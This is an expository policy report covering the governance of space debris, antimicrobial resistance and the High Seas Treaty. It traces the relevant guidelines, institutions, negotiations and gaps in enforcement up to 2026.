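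Accidental and unexplained break-ups have not become rarer. ESA counts 9.8 a year over the past two decades, against an average of 9.3 since the space age began, although many more objects could now break up. The break-ups do seem to leave less long-lasting debris. Those whose fragments mostly stay in orbit for more than ten years have averaged 1.5 a year over the past two decades, compared with 2.3 over the whole period. But a single flawed design can reverse this improvement. Propulsion failures caused most of the more than 3,000 fragments that new break-ups added to the catalogue in 2024. One was in the upper stage of China's Long March 6A, a model that had already broken up in 2022.

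Compliance with the disposal rules is easier to measure, though ESA has to estimate how long each object will stay in orbit. The ranges below run from the worst year to the best over roughly the past decade. The low-orbit figures exclude objects that would have come down within the time limit on their own.

| | Cleared within 25 years | Cleared within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites in low orbit | 5–85% | 5–65% |
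| Rocket stages in low orbit | 45–90% | 30–80% |
| Satellites in geostationary orbit | 70–90% moved to a graveyard orbit | No equivalent rule |

The trend is upwards in all three rows. The share of rocket stages that operators steer down after launch has also risen, from 10 per cent to more than 65 per cent in a decade.

It is less clear how much of this improvement the guidelines caused. Constellations account for part of it, and nearly 90 per cent of their satellites work in orbits low enough to meet the 25-year limit without any effort. Companies have commercial reasons to fly low, such as faster connections, and the owner of several thousand satellites has more to lose from debris than the owner of one. Only 57 per cent of the satellites heavier than a tonne that have stopped working since 2020 will come down within 25 years.

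ESA judges that compliance with either limit is still too low to keep low orbit usable in the long run. Its risk index adds up each object's potential to cause further collisions, and the target for the index is based on traffic before the constellations. If current practices continue, the index will reach four times the target in 200 years. ESA adds that meeting the common goal of 90 per cent successful disposal would not reduce the debris, and that the rate needs to approach 100 per cent.

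### From guideline to licence

A guideline can still become binding on a company through its own government. Governments usually meet their treaty duty to supervise private space companies by licensing them, and a regulator can copy a guideline into the licence conditions. The company must then submit a disposal plan before launch, and it faces a fine or the loss of future licences if it breaks the plan. The compendium of debris rules in UNOOSA (2025) has entries for Tunisia and the United States, among others. The IADC lists a French technical regulation of June 2024 and a Russian national standard of 2008 among its sources.

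The best-known rule comes from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites because they use radio frequencies. In September 2022 it shortened the 25-year limit to five years for satellites in low orbit, with two years' notice. The rule also applies to foreign satellites whose owners want to serve American customers, so a company that wants that market cannot avoid it just by registering elsewhere. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions in a small way.

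The FCC has shown that it will punish a breach. In 2023 the broadcaster Dish agreed to pay $150,000 for leaving a geostationary satellite well short of the graveyard orbit in its approved plan. The sum was trivial for a company of that size, but it was the commission's first penalty over debris.

Experts told GAO that satellite operators now largely comply with the five-year limit. ESA's global figures are much less favorable, but both can be true because ESA also counts older satellites and those of countries with looser rules, and its ranges include years before the American rule existed.

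Licensing has two large gaps. A government does not normally need a licence for its own military launches or missile tests, so licensing would not have covered the worst deliberate break-ups, those of 2007 and 2021. Licences also apply only to future missions, whereas much of the danger comes from hardware that operators abandoned decades ago, some of it before any guidelines existed.

### Why nobody owns removal

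Large derelict objects in crowded orbits are the main long-term source of new fragments. GAO's *On the Horizon*, an April 2026 report on emerging technologies, cites studies in which removing at least five of them a year slows the growth of debris. In the report's scenario for the coming decade, space-faring nations remove five to ten a year, which keeps the mass of debris at altitudes of 400 to 800 kilometres at its 2025 level.

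The technology for removing debris is partly ready. In 2018 a European test mission netted a dummy satellite, and the next year it harpooned a second target. In early 2025 an American company's craft towed a geostationary communications satellite into a graveyard orbit, and a Chinese craft reportedly did something similar a few years earlier. ESA is paying for ClearSpace-1, a mission meant to grip a piece of debris with robotic arms and drag it into the atmosphere. These methods suit large objects that are not tumbling. Nothing yet works for the far more numerous small pieces, and nobody runs a routine removal service.

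Ownership is the first legal obstacle to removing debris. The state that registered a space object keeps jurisdiction over it for as long as it exists, and no rule treats a derelict object as abandoned, whereas maritime salvage law can treat a wreck that way. An American company that wants to remove a Soviet rocket stage therefore needs Russia's consent. ESA cannot trace 11,087 of the objects in its count, almost a quarter, to any launch, so there is no known state to ask for consent to remove them.

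GAO describes some ways around this. Under a "notice-and-wait" procedure, a company would announce a dangerous object of unknown origin, wait for a set period and remove it if no state objected. For debris whose owner is known, governments could sign agreements giving one another blanket permission to remove it. Lawyers have not yet established whether either approach would comply with the Outer Space Treaty, but the experts GAO consulted were confident that solutions would follow once a major country began removing debris in earnest.

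Liability law gives owners little reason to remove dead satellites quickly. A state pays for damage in orbit only if it was at fault, and the law does not define fault for a satellite that drifts uncontrolled. After the 2009 collision, Russia could argue that no binding rule had required it to remove Cosmos 2251, and that only Iridium's satellite could have moved out of the way. Neither Russia nor the United States is known to have made a claim under the Liability Convention.

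Removing debris, however, exposes a state to new liability. If a capture goes wrong and scatters fragments, the state that attempted it could plausibly be found at fault. If a large piece survives re-entry and lands on someone, the stricter rule for damage on the ground applies. A government that leaves its derelict objects in orbit can expect to pay nothing for a long time, perhaps centuries.

GAO describes a commons problem in which no single operator has enough reason to pay for removing debris that others made, because the whole industry shares the benefit. Insurance does not provide that incentive, since operators insure about half of satellites at launch but rarely insure them in orbit. GAO suggests a fee for using orbits, with the proceeds going to removal companies, or a bond that operators would forfeit if they failed to dispose of a satellite. If today's operators mostly comply,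 the bond would raise little money for removing old debris.

COPUOS is the obvious place to settle these questions, but it decides by consensus, so any of the states with the most debris in orbit could block a duty to clean up. Military suspicion also makes agreement harder, because a craft that can seize a dead satellite can also seize a working one.

### Two readings of the record

Defenders of soft law have a good case. Space agencies from rival countries, including China, Russia and the United States, agreed on detailed technical rules when COPUOS could not produce any treaty. They have revised those rules four times since 2002, far more easily than states could have amended a treaty. National regulators then made some of the rules binding and tightened them without waiting for the slowest government. A treaty drafted in 2002 would probably have fixed the 25-year limit in law, and states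 might still be arguing about how to change it.

Critics can reply that the guidelines have taken the place of an owner. No organization is responsible for checking compliance, so the best figures come from a European agency that publishes them voluntarily. Nobody can order a state to stop using a rocket stage that keeps exploding, and nobody collects money for debris removal. The guidelines may also make governments feel that they have dealt with the problem, though this is hard to prove because the alternative may have been no agreement at all. GAO sees a similar danger in debris removal, where a few successful missions could create the impression of a "solved problem".

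Each side has the stronger case on a different part of the hazard. Emptying a fuel tank is cheap and protects the operator's own satellites, so voluntary rules had a fair chance of working, and the figures for rocket stages suggest that they helped. Removing a derelict is expensive and mostly benefits others, and 48 years after the warning, no guideline obliges anyone, even morally, to do it. GAO reports that the major agencies are investing in removal partly because they doubt that voluntary compliance will be enough.

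A first agreement on removing debris may not need COPUOS. Most of the large derelicts in low orbit are Russian, American or Chinese, so a deal among those three governments could cover most of the danger, much as a few industrial countries could decide whether CFCs were phased out. But CFC makers had substitutes to sell, and none of the three governments would earn anything by bringing down its old rocket stages.

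## Antimicrobial resistance, 1998 to 2026

Many people contribute to antimicrobial resistance, whereas only a few parties left the large derelicts in low orbit. Anyone who prescribes an antibiotic, sells one over the counter or mixes one into pig feed adds a little to the problem. Four international bodies now share responsibility for addressing it.

### How the hazard works

In any large population of bacteria, a few may carry a trait that lets them survive a particular drug. The drug kills the rest, and the survivors multiply. Many bacteria can also pass resistance genes to one another, sometimes across species, so resistance that began on a farm can end up in a microbe that infects people. Farmers give livestock antibiotics to treat or prevent disease and, in some countries, to speed growth. Growers also spray antibiotics on some crops. Drug residues and resistant microbes wash into rivers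 from farms, hospitals and drug factories. People, animals and food carry resistant microbes across borders.

A country that uses antibiotics sparingly bears the whole burden of restraint but gets only part of the benefit, because resistant strains keep arriving from elsewhere. An individual doctor has a similar incentive to prescribe, because her patient is sick now and any harm from one more prescription will fall on strangers, probably years later.

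### Counting the deaths

The standard estimates come from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project, led from the universities of Washington and Oxford, which published its latest results in The Lancet in September 2024. It estimated that bacterial resistance was associated with 4.71 million deaths in 2021 and directly caused 1.14 million of them. The larger figure is relative to a world in which the resistant infections had not happened, and the smaller is relative to one in which the same people caught the same infections but the drugs worked. A frail patient with resistant pneumonia who would have died even if the drugs had worked counts only in the larger figure.

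The researchers estimate how many people died of infections, which bacteria were responsible, what share of those bacteria resisted each drug, and how much resistance raised the risk of death. Few countries can supply all four numbers, so the researchers fill the gaps with statistical models that use data from elsewhere. An opinion article, Down To Earth's *AMR Awareness Week*, says about 80 per cent of countries have no way to monitor resistance and argues that the death counts are probably too low. The researchers' own range for deaths associated with resistance in 2021 is 4.23 to 5.19 million.

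Its forecast is 39 million direct deaths between 2025 and 2050, with a range of 33 to 46 million. News reports, including Down To Earth's *79th World Health Assembly pushes for stronger global action on antimicrobial resistance*, tend to say "up to 39 million", but that figure is the central estimate. Ezeobi (2026), in *AMR Benchmark Finds Progress Against Superbugs but Urges Faster Action*, reports that the yearly toll in 2050 would be nearly two million direct deaths and more than eight million associated ones. The forecast extends past trends, so a new class of antibiotics or an unusually successful resistant strain would make it inaccurate.

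### From one agency to four

In May 1998 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, urged governments to stop sales of antibiotics without a prescription, control infections better and reduce the use of antibiotics in food animals. Doctors had known about resistance since the 1940s, but 1998 is a reasonable date for when governments began treating it as a shared problem. WHO followed with a global strategy, published on 11 September 2001. Neither the resolution nor the strategy was binding. Health ministries had agreed to both, but agriculture ministries mostly decided what farmers could give their animals.

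The international mandate was split along the same lines. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Organisation for Animal Health (WOAH) had been working with WHO on resistance since about 2010. UNEP, which deals with the pollution side, joined them in 2022, and the group became known as the Quadripartite. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025) lists resistance among the "new areas of work" that UNEP's member states gave it only at the end of 2025.

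Political attention revived in 2014, when the Netherlands hosted the first ministerial conference on the subject. The World Health Assembly adopted a Global Action Plan the next year and asked every government to write a national plan within two years. In September 2016 the UN General Assembly held a high-level meeting. The Secretary-General then set up an Inter-Agency Coordination Group to propose a better arrangement.

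In 2019 the group recommended a Global Leaders Group to press governments for action, a partnership platform for officials, companies and charities, and an independent panel to assess the evidence. The leaders' group started in November 2020 and the platform in 2022. The four bodies also set up a joint secretariat, housed at WHO. *From dialogue to progress* (2026), by ReAct, a network that campaigns on antibiotic resistance, also lists a trust fund, a yearly survey in which countries assess themselves, and further ministerial conferences in 2019, 2022 and 2024. At the 2022 conference, in Muscat, 47 countries backed the first dated targets for antimicrobial use in people and animals.

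The General Assembly took up the subject again in September 2024 and adopted a declaration that aims to cut deaths associated with bacterial resistance by 10 per cent by 2030, from a 2019 baseline of 4.95 million. No other text has come as close to a measurable commitment on the hazard itself, but it will be hard to tell whether governments have met the target, because a 10 per cent fall is about as large as the margin of error on the 2021 estimate. That estimate is already below the baseline, but part of the difference probably comes from changes in method and from the pandemic, when people caught fewer other infections.

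### The panel that was due in 2025

Researchers publish more than 25,000 papers a year on antimicrobial resistance, according to the Center for Global Development's *Proposals for improving the Draft 1 of the Founding document*, a joint submission by scientists, foundations and campaigners. The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance would assess this literature for governments, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate science. It would have no power over anyone's use of drugs, yet the four bodies have struggled to create it.

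WHO consulted on terms of reference in 2020, a year after the coordination group's recommendation, but the consultation ended without agreement. The General Assembly revived the idea in its 2024 declaration, inviting the four bodies to establish the panel in 2025 after consulting all member states and "making use of existing resources". In March 2025 the four bodies published a timetable, the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Roadmap for Establishing an Independent Panel for Evidence for Action* (2025). It allowed nine months for a review of existing panels, consultations, the founding documents and a launch in December, preferably alongside a UN meeting.

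The main dispute was over who would control the panel. In the IPCC, governments are the members and approve the summaries of its reports line by line, which gives them a stake in the findings but also a chance to soften them. The first version of the founding document, known as the zero draft, leaned towards this model. It put a plenary that included member states at the top. The plenary would elect six scientists nominated by the four bodies and approve a programme of work drafted by the secretariat. The European society for clinical microbiology, ESCMID, protested in its *Contribution to the zero draft of the IPEA founding document* that the General Assembly had known about panels of this kind and had chosen the word "independent" instead.

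The four bodies published a very different draft on 11 November 2025. They had deleted the plenary and made the panel's decision-making body a committee of 30 experts serving in a personal capacity. States would attend as observers, with the same status as any other interested party. States had until late November to comment, and the panel was due to launch on 10 December at the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi.

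The South Centre, a research organisation run by developing countries, set out the objections in *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2025). It accepted that the simpler structure had advantages but asked why the four bodies had removed governments from decisions. Observers pay their own way, so the governments least able to send somebody to meetings would have the least say over the panel's work, although their people suffer most from resistant infections. The joint submission's signatories, who welcomed the experts' new authority, also wanted a clear way for governments to take part.

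Both groups objected to the role that the four bodies had kept for themselves, which was to act as the secretariat, draft the work programme, choose the first experts and each hold a seat on the committee. The South Centre thought that this threatened the panel's independence and that the four should be observers. The signatories of the joint submission wanted the experts, not the secretariat, to set priorities. They also objected to a rule that counted experience as a serving government official or company manager as a qualification for membership. On paper, the four bodies had moved control from states to experts, but critics thought that much of it would go to the four bodies themselves.

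The event on 10 December went ahead but did not launch the panel. The Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR's *Science to inform Transformative Policies* describes it as an occasion to "advance discussions" on establishing the panel. The secretariat later gave 2026 as the launch year. Consultations were still under way in April 2026, when *Why the IPEA matters now*, a brief from the non-profit antibiotic developer GARDP and several partners, identified a legal problem. An invitation from the General Assembly does not by itself give four organisations with separate rules and governing bodies the authority to create a joint panel. They had to find a legal route that all of them could use. The UN's scientific panel on AI did not face this problem because the General Assembly created it directly.

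In September 2026, United Nations University's *The Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance* (2026) still described the panel as "forthcoming". By November, the joint secretariat had terms of reference, a procedure for selecting members, a conflict-of-interest policy and a process for choosing topics. But according to *Help shape the future of global AMR evidence and policy!* (2026), from Global Strategy Lab, a Toronto research centre that was surveying experts on what the panel should study, the four bodies had not yet established it and would do so "later this year". On the latest public evidence, the panel did not exist at the start of December 2026, seven years after the coordination group recommended it.

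It is unclear how much of the delay came from the dispute over control, since the legal question and the shortage of money might have been enough on their own to miss the 2025 date. The dispute did force a redesign weeks before the planned launch. It may also reduce the panel's influence, because governments with no part in its decisions will find its reports easier to ignore.

### The action plan of 2026

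The revision of the Global Action Plan went more smoothly. WHO's executive board could not agree on the text at its session early in 2026, and its members decided to keep negotiating informally. The World Health Assembly adopted the plan, which covers 2026 to 2036, at its meeting of 18 to 23 May.

Jean-Pierre Nyemazi, acting head of WHO's antimicrobial resistance department, told reporters that the 2015 plan had been "heavily focused on human health", according to allAfrica's *Nigeria*. He said all four bodies had drafted the new plan, which put more weight on prevention, governance, behaviour and measurable targets.

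The plan probably succeeded where the panel stalled because the assembly already had the authority to adopt it and because it is not legally binding. A government that dislikes a paragraph of the plan can leave it undone. It is harder for a government to ignore who sits on a panel, because those experts may publish findings that embarrass it for years. The assembly's authority is still limited, as it was in 1998, because it represents health ministries and cannot commit the governing bodies of FAO, WOAH or UNEP, whatever their staff contributed to the draft.

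### Plans without budgets

Coordination has been better at producing plans than at getting them funded or carried out. According to *AMR Awareness Week*, 178 countries have written national action plans, but only 11 per cent of them, about 20 countries, have set aside a budget. The article is a polemic against WHO, but a friendlier source gives a similar figure. Fletcher (2026), in *Governments Asked To Recommit To Fighting Antimicrobial Resistance At Ministerial Meeting*, reports that a draft compact ministers were due to consider at a conference in Abuja, Nigeria, puts the share of adequately financed plans at about 10 per cent. More than two-thirds of countries had not begun to carry out their plans, according to *Science Policy Interfaces in Global Environmental Governance* (2025).

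In the 2024 declaration, governments set a goal of funded plans in at least 60 per cent of countries by 2030, which requires the share to rise about sixfold. They also wanted $100 million for the trust fund that helps poorer countries start their plans. Since then donors have cut aid heavily, and Fletcher describes the UN bodies in charge as short of money and unsure of their leadership. The Abuja conference has moved from June to 6–8 December 2026.

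There is no sign that international action has reduced the hazard. ReAct notes that antibiotic use is still rising worldwide, and Fletcher cites an August 2026 study that found persistent overuse in people in 72 per cent of the countries and territories with data. New drugs are not making up for this. Ezeobi reports that large research-based companies had cut their antimicrobial pipelines by 35 per cent since 2021. The first non-binding text on resistance came in 1998, the same year as the warning, but 28 years later there is still no binding text, and nobody can credit a measured effect to any text.

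### Does the hazard have an owner?

Describing antimicrobial resistance as a risk without an international owner needs some defence, because WHO has led on it since the beginning. WHO wrote the strategies, runs the main surveillance system and hosts the joint secretariat. Its constitutional objective certainly includes protecting people from untreatable infections, whereas COPUOS has no comparable responsibility for abandoned rocket stages.

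WHO leads the response to antimicrobial resistance, but it is not responsible for preventing it. Governments have asked WHO to give advice, collect data and convene meetings. They have not authorised it to inspect hospitals, limit a country's antimicrobial consumption or tell farmers what to feed their pigs, which is a matter for other bodies anyway. If resistance keeps rising, WHO can point to FAO, FAO can point to agriculture ministries, and all four agencies can say that governments did not fund their plans. By the definition used for the other hazards, antimicrobial resistance is an orphan risk, though a borderline one. Readers who think a clear lead agency is enough for ownership could reasonably leave it out.

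Experts disagree about what is missing. Some think that resistance has too many owners. ReAct describes a "fragmented" system whose mechanisms have unclear mandates and relations with one another, and *AMR Awareness Week* says that none of the four agencies has taken the lead. It proposes a secretariat at UN headquarters to hold agencies and governments to their targets. ReAct wants the ministerial conferences to become a regular review, modeled on the climate treaty's COP, which compares countries' reports with what they promised.

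The other diagnosis is that resistance lacks binding rules. Some governments formally called for a treaty at the 2019 ministerial conference in Noordwijk. ReAct does not go that far, but it wants states to consider whether soft law can deliver the 2024 targets or whether they will eventually need a binding agreement. Treaty proposals usually rest on a bargain in which poorer countries would restrict antibiotic use and richer ones would pay for access to medicines and the development of new drugs. Because each side needs something from the other, resistance offers a better basis for a treaty than space debris does.

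The assembly could adopt such a treaty without creating a new institution. WHO's constitution lets the assembly adopt conventions by a two-thirds vote, as it did for tobacco in 2003 and pandemics in 2025.

Experience since 2015 suggests that coordination is not the main problem. Governments have added a joint secretariat, a leaders' group, a platform, a fund and a cycle of conferences, yet about nine in ten national plans still lack a budget. A single lead agency would depend on the same finance ministries for money. Nobody has tried a treaty, so the fact that it hasn't failed is not evidence that it would work.

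A treaty would also be hard to enforce. The Montreal Protocol worked partly because members could refuse to sell CFCs to outsiders. No decent government would do the same with antibiotics, because patients would die. Limits on antibiotic use could do harm even in member countries. Nyemazi pointed out that many regions cannot obtain existing antibiotics, and doctors there may be right to prescribe more.

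Trade pressure is easier to apply to meat. The European Union bans its farmers from using antibiotics to speed animal growth, and it has legislated to apply the same rule to imports. WOAH's animal health standards already matter in trade disputes because World Trade Organization rules refer to them. An agreement limited to farming could build on both, and only relatively few exporting countries would need to join. It would do nothing about clinics without clean water or pharmacies that sell antibiotics to anyone who asks, and fixing those problems takes money that most national plans lack.

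## Marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction, 2004 to 2026

In 2004, governments began discussing a treaty on marine life beyond any country's waters. They adopted the text on 19 June 2023, and it entered into force on 17 January 2026. Diplomats call it the BBNJ Agreement, after "biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction", and campaigners call it the High Seas Treaty. None of the other four hazards has its own binding global treaty, and nobody has yet tried one for antimicrobial resistance.

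### A body for each activity

The waters outside national control, and the seabed under them, make up nearly two-thirds of the ocean. Before 2026, different international bodies governed different activities there. Regional fisheries bodies, each a group of states that fish in the same part of the ocean, set catch limits for tuna, squid and other stocks. IMO regulated ships, and the International Seabed Authority regulated mining.

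To protect a chain of undersea mountains covered in slow-growing coral, for example, the fisheries body could ban trawling there, IMO could route ships around it, and the Seabed Authority could refuse to license miners. No single body could do all three, and none was responsible for adding up the damage from all the activities. If a new activity, such as running a floating energy plant, had fallen outside all their remits, its only regulator would have been the government whose flag the plant flew.

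The law of the sea required states to assess projects that might seriously harm the marine environment, but only "as far as practicable". It set no common standard for the assessments and created no body to review them.

Some regional groups went further. In 2010, governments around the north-east Atlantic declared protected areas on the high seas through the OSPAR Commission, but the commission has no power over fishing. The body that manages Antarctic marine life created a very large reserve in the Ross Sea in 2016. It decides by consensus, and China and Russia have since blocked its proposals for other large reserves. The parties to the biodiversity convention agreed scientific criteria in 2008 for identifying ecologically important areas and have described more than 300, but they can't protect the ones on the high seas. Less than 1 per cent of the high seas is under full or high protection,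 according to an explainer from the London School of Economics.

Marine genetic resources, the material from marine plants, animals and microbes that has scientific or commercial value, had no regulator. Only a few countries have the ships and submersibles to collect them.

### Seven years of study, 2004 to 2011

In November 2004 the UN General Assembly set up a working group to study the conservation of marine life beyond national jurisdiction. The group was open to every UN member but could only discuss and recommend. It first met in 2006.

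The members disagreed most about who owned the genetic material. The Law of the Sea Convention (UNCLOS) declares the international seabed and its resources the "common heritage of mankind", but defines those resources as minerals. Developing countries, negotiating as the G77, argued that the principle should also cover living things, so that the countries able to collect them would have to share the profits. The United States, Japan and Russia, among others, replied that the freedom of the high seas applied, and anyone could collect an organism just as anyone could catch a fish. The European Union cared more about protected areas and environmental assessments.

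This left governments with little to trade, because those that wanted marine reserves had no reason to discuss royalties, and those that wanted royalties had little reason to discuss closing waters their own fleets might one day fish. The working group met again in 2008 and 2010 without agreeing to negotiate a treaty.

The breakthrough came in 2011, when the European Union and the G77 agreed to support each other's demands. The working group then recommended a process that could lead to a treaty, and it named the subjects that the process would have to cover. SPREP (2025) lists the four elements of this package:

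- marine genetic resources, including the sharing of benefits
- area-based management tools, including marine protected areas
- environmental impact assessments
- capacity building and the transfer of marine technology

An area-based management tool is any set of special rules for a defined area of ocean. States had to negotiate the four elements "together and as a whole", so none could accept the reserves and reject the royalties.

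### From the package to a text, 2012 to 2023

The package left open whether there would be a treaty. At the Rio+20 summit in June 2012, many governments wanted to launch negotiations, but a few, including the United States and Russia, resisted. The summit's declaration promised only that the General Assembly would decide by its 2014–15 session. That deadline helped bring about a decision. The working group recommended a treaty in January 2015, and in June the assembly adopted resolution 69/292, deciding to develop one (UNSW, *BBNJ Agreement progress towards implementation*, 2025).

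A preparatory committee then met four times in 2016 and 2017 but could not agree on a draft. It ended with two lists, one of points on which most delegations converged and one of points on which they did not. The second list contained nearly all the important issues: the legal status of genetic resources, payments for using them, and who would decide on protected areas.

The assembly went ahead regardless, and on 24 December 2017 it adopted resolution 72/249, which convened a conference to write the treaty (MedPAN, a network of people who manage Mediterranean marine reserves, and Climate Diplomacy both date the mandate from it). Under the resolution, delegates had to make every effort to reach consensus but could decide by a two-thirds vote if they failed. COPUOS has never had such a fallback for space debris. A state that opposed the treaty could no longer stop it by refusing to agree, although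 nobody wanted to adopt it over the objections of the states with the largest fleets.

| Conference session | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2018 | Delegates discussed the four elements without a draft |
| March–April 2019 | They worked through a paper of options from the president, Rena Lee of Singapore |
| August 2019 | They negotiated over a first draft treaty |
| March 2022 | The fourth session took place two years late because of the pandemic and did not finish |
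| August 2022 | The fifth session ran out of time, and Lee suspended it instead of closing it |
| February–March 2023 | Delegates agreed the text on 4 March, after negotiating through the last night and the following day |
| June 2023 | The conference adopted the treaty by consensus on 19 June |

Disagreements over money and genetic data delayed the end of the talks. The draft that the United Nations (2023) circulated for the last round still had square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed, around the definition of the data that companies and scientists derive from marine organisms. Negotiators settled this within two weeks at the resumed session. A working group of lawyers and translators then spent the spring making the versions in the UN's six languages match.

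In June, Russia told the conference that it distanced itself from the consensus and complained that the text undermined existing agreements, but it did not force a vote.

The treaty needed sixty ratifications to enter into force. Morocco's was the sixtieth, on 19 September 2025, and the treaty entered into force 120 days later, according to Karsu's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*. That was 28 months after it opened for signature. *The high seas biodiversity treaty*, from the Paris policy institute IDDRI, gives four years as the average for recent environmental treaties.

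If 2004 counts as the year of the warning, governments took 7 years to agree on the first non-binding text on the whole subject, the 2011 package, 19 years to adopt a binding one, and 22 years to bring it into force. No effect has been measured yet. Starting from 2004 understates the delay, since biologists had already been worried about trawling on undersea mountains for some years. In 2006 the General Assembly also called on fisheries bodies to protect vulnerable seabed ecosystems from bottom fishing, but that resolution covered only one activity.

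### Genetic resources for conservation

The treaty does not settle whether marine genetic resources are the common heritage of humankind or free for anyone to take under the freedoms of the high seas. It lists both principles, one directly after the other, and delegates agreed on procedures that work under either.

No state may claim the resources as its own. A party must file a notice in the treaty's public database, the Clearing-House Mechanism, before its scientists or companies collect the resources. Each batch gets an identifier meant to let others trace it from the research ship to a commercial product. Parties must share benefits, including money and access to samples, data and training. The system has started to work on a small scale, and the United Nations lists two notifications of planned collections for 2026.

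Developed countries that join the treaty must pay into a special fund every year from the start, whether or not anyone has made money from a deep-sea microbe. The treaty requires this because it is difficult to trace an enzyme from a vent to a washing powder twenty years later, and some governments expected that poorer countries would wait a very long time for royalties. Each yearly payment equals half of the country's assessed share of the treaty's ordinary budget. The COP may later replace this with another method, such as a levy on sales, by consensus or, failing that, by a three-quarters vote.

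These sums will be small, because a treaty secretariat's budget is small, but they were enough for the G77 to say it had obtained money and for the industrial countries to say they had not accepted a royalty. LSE notes that states still disagree about whether the duty to share benefits covers genetic sequences once they are in public databases, and about which countries count as "developed" for the purpose of paying.

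### The clause on existing bodies

The other bargain protected the fisheries bodies, the IMO and the Seabed Authority. The General Assembly wrote it into the 2015 resolution, before anybody had drafted an article of the treaty. Under the final text, parties must interpret and apply the treaty in a manner that "does not undermine" relevant legal instruments and relevant global, regional and sectoral bodies.

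Delegates disagreed about what "undermining" meant. Suppose a fisheries body allows trawling on an undersea mountain, and the COP wants to ban it. On one view, the ban would not undermine the fisheries body, because that body is also supposed to conserve marine life and the ban would help. On the other view, the ban would override a decision that belonged to the fisheries body. The second view leaves the COP very little to do wherever another body has a mandate, even if that body has never used it.

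The preparatory committee debated three models. Under a global model, the COP would have adopted protected areas and all the rules inside them. Under a regional model, the existing bodies would have kept every decision and the treaty would have supplied general principles. The result is the third model, a hybrid in which the COP creates the protected area and other bodies keep control over their own activities in it.

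Fishing states had clear reasons to insist on the clause. They already had seats in the fisheries bodies, where membership is small and many decisions need consensus. In a COP open to every country, including landlocked ones, a large majority of members would have no high-seas fleet, and the COP could decide by vote. Without the clause, those members could have closed fishing grounds without giving up any high-seas fishing of their own.

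### How a protected area will come about

No one has yet taken a proposal through the treaty's procedure, which works as follows.

1. One or more parties send the secretariat a proposal. It must describe the area, the reasons for protecting it and the activities there, and it must include a draft management plan.
2. The secretariat publishes the proposal, and the Scientific and Technical Body, a committee of experts, reviews it.
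3. The sponsors consult other states, existing bodies, scientists, and Indigenous peoples and local communities, and then revise the proposal.
4. The Scientific and Technical Body assesses the revised version and makes a recommendation to the COP.
5. The COP decides.

The COP must first seek consensus on a proposed reserve. If that fails, the parties can declare, by two-thirds of those present and voting, that they have exhausted every effort to reach consensus. They can then create the reserve by a three-quarters vote, whereas most other matters of substance need only two-thirds. With 110 parties voting, it would take 74 votes to end the search for consensus and 83 to create the reserve, so 28 votes against could block it.

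A decision binds all parties after 120 days, except those that object in writing before then. *The BBNJ Agreement enters into force*, a digest by the London law firm Fietta, sets out the conditions for objecting. An objector must show that the decision conflicts with the treaty or with the objector's rights under UNCLOS, that the decision unjustifiably discriminates against it, or that it cannot practicably comply for the time being. It must also take other measures of equivalent effect as far as practicable. The objection lasts three years, and the state can renew it.

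IDDRI says the drafters included this opt-out reluctantly. It weakens the treaty, because the state most likely to object is the one whose ships are in the area. It is still much better than the Antarctic body's consensus rule, under which one unwilling government can block a reserve for everyone. Under this treaty, an objector can exempt itself by giving its reasons publicly, and everyone else remains bound.

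One of the first candidates is a stretch of the Salas y Gómez and Nazca ridges, two chains of undersea mountains off Chile and Peru. Chile and Panama are organising talks on a joint proposal, according to La República's *Tratado de Alta Mar* (2026). If the COP adopts the proposal, it can set rules for activities that no other body governs and, in cooperation with existing bodies, adopt measures compatible with theirs. It can only recommend measures that fall within another body's powers, so a ban on squid fishing would have to come from the regional fisheries body, a change in shipping routes from IMO, and a ban on mining from the Seabed Authority.

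The recommendations may carry more weight than the word suggests, because many of the same states sit in all these bodies and the treaty requires its parties to promote its aims there. But a government's delegates will often come from different ministries. It usually sends fisheries officials to the fisheries body and will probably send diplomats or environment officials to the COP. Antibiotics present the same problem, because health and agriculture ministries share responsibility for them.

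The north-east Atlantic is a somewhat encouraging case. The fisheries body there closed several areas to bottom fishing in 2009, and the OSPAR Commission created protected areas in 2010 that largely overlapped with them. In 2014 the two bodies agreed to exchange information and consult regularly. But both bodies have few members, mostly European, and fishing above the seabed continued.

The COP can also adopt emergency measures without first completing the full procedure if a disaster threatens serious or irreversible harm to life in an area.

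### Impact assessments stay with governments

The treaty sets two thresholds for environmental impact assessments. A party must screen any planned activity under its control that may have "more than a minor or transitory effect" on the marine environment, or whose effects are poorly understood. It must carry out a full assessment if the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes. The party must also consult those affected and publish the report, and the Scientific and Technical Body can comment.

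The government that controls the activity then decides whether it goes ahead. If it does, the government must monitor and report on the effects. During the negotiations, some states wanted the COP to make this decision, at least for the most damaging projects, but too many governments refused.

The new rules improve on the earlier law of the sea, which let a state assess a project in private. Other parties can now read the report and object publicly, and courts may use it. But LSE points out that the threshold for a full assessment is still ambiguous, and the government applying it may be the one that wants the project.

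### What stayed outside

The treaty's largest omission is fishing, the activity that does the most direct damage to ocean life. The rules on genetic resources exclude it, and in protected areas the treaty leaves it to the fisheries bodies. The duty to assess impacts could in principle apply to a fishery, but a party can skip the treaty's assessment if another body already requires an equivalent one.

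The treaty does not apply to warships, military aircraft or naval support vessels. Other government ships on non-commercial service are exempt from everything except the provisions on genetic resources, which had to cover them because state research vessels do much of the collecting. The Seabed Authority still regulates seabed mining.

The United States is not a party to UNCLOS or to the High Seas Treaty, which it signed in September 2023 but has not ratified. The consequences are clearest in seabed mining. *China's Xiamen joins the bid to host High Seas Treaty secretariat* (2026) reports that the US ocean agency NOAA simplified its permit procedure for mining in international waters in January 2026, and that the American subsidiary of a Canadian company then applied for rights over about 65,000 square kilometres between Hawaii and Mexico. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state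 newspaper with an obvious interest in the story, but the application itself is not in dispute. A US permit would bypass the Seabed Authority, and the new treaty gives its parties no means to stop it.

Russia, which had distanced itself from the text, let the two-year signature period close without signing. It can still accede.

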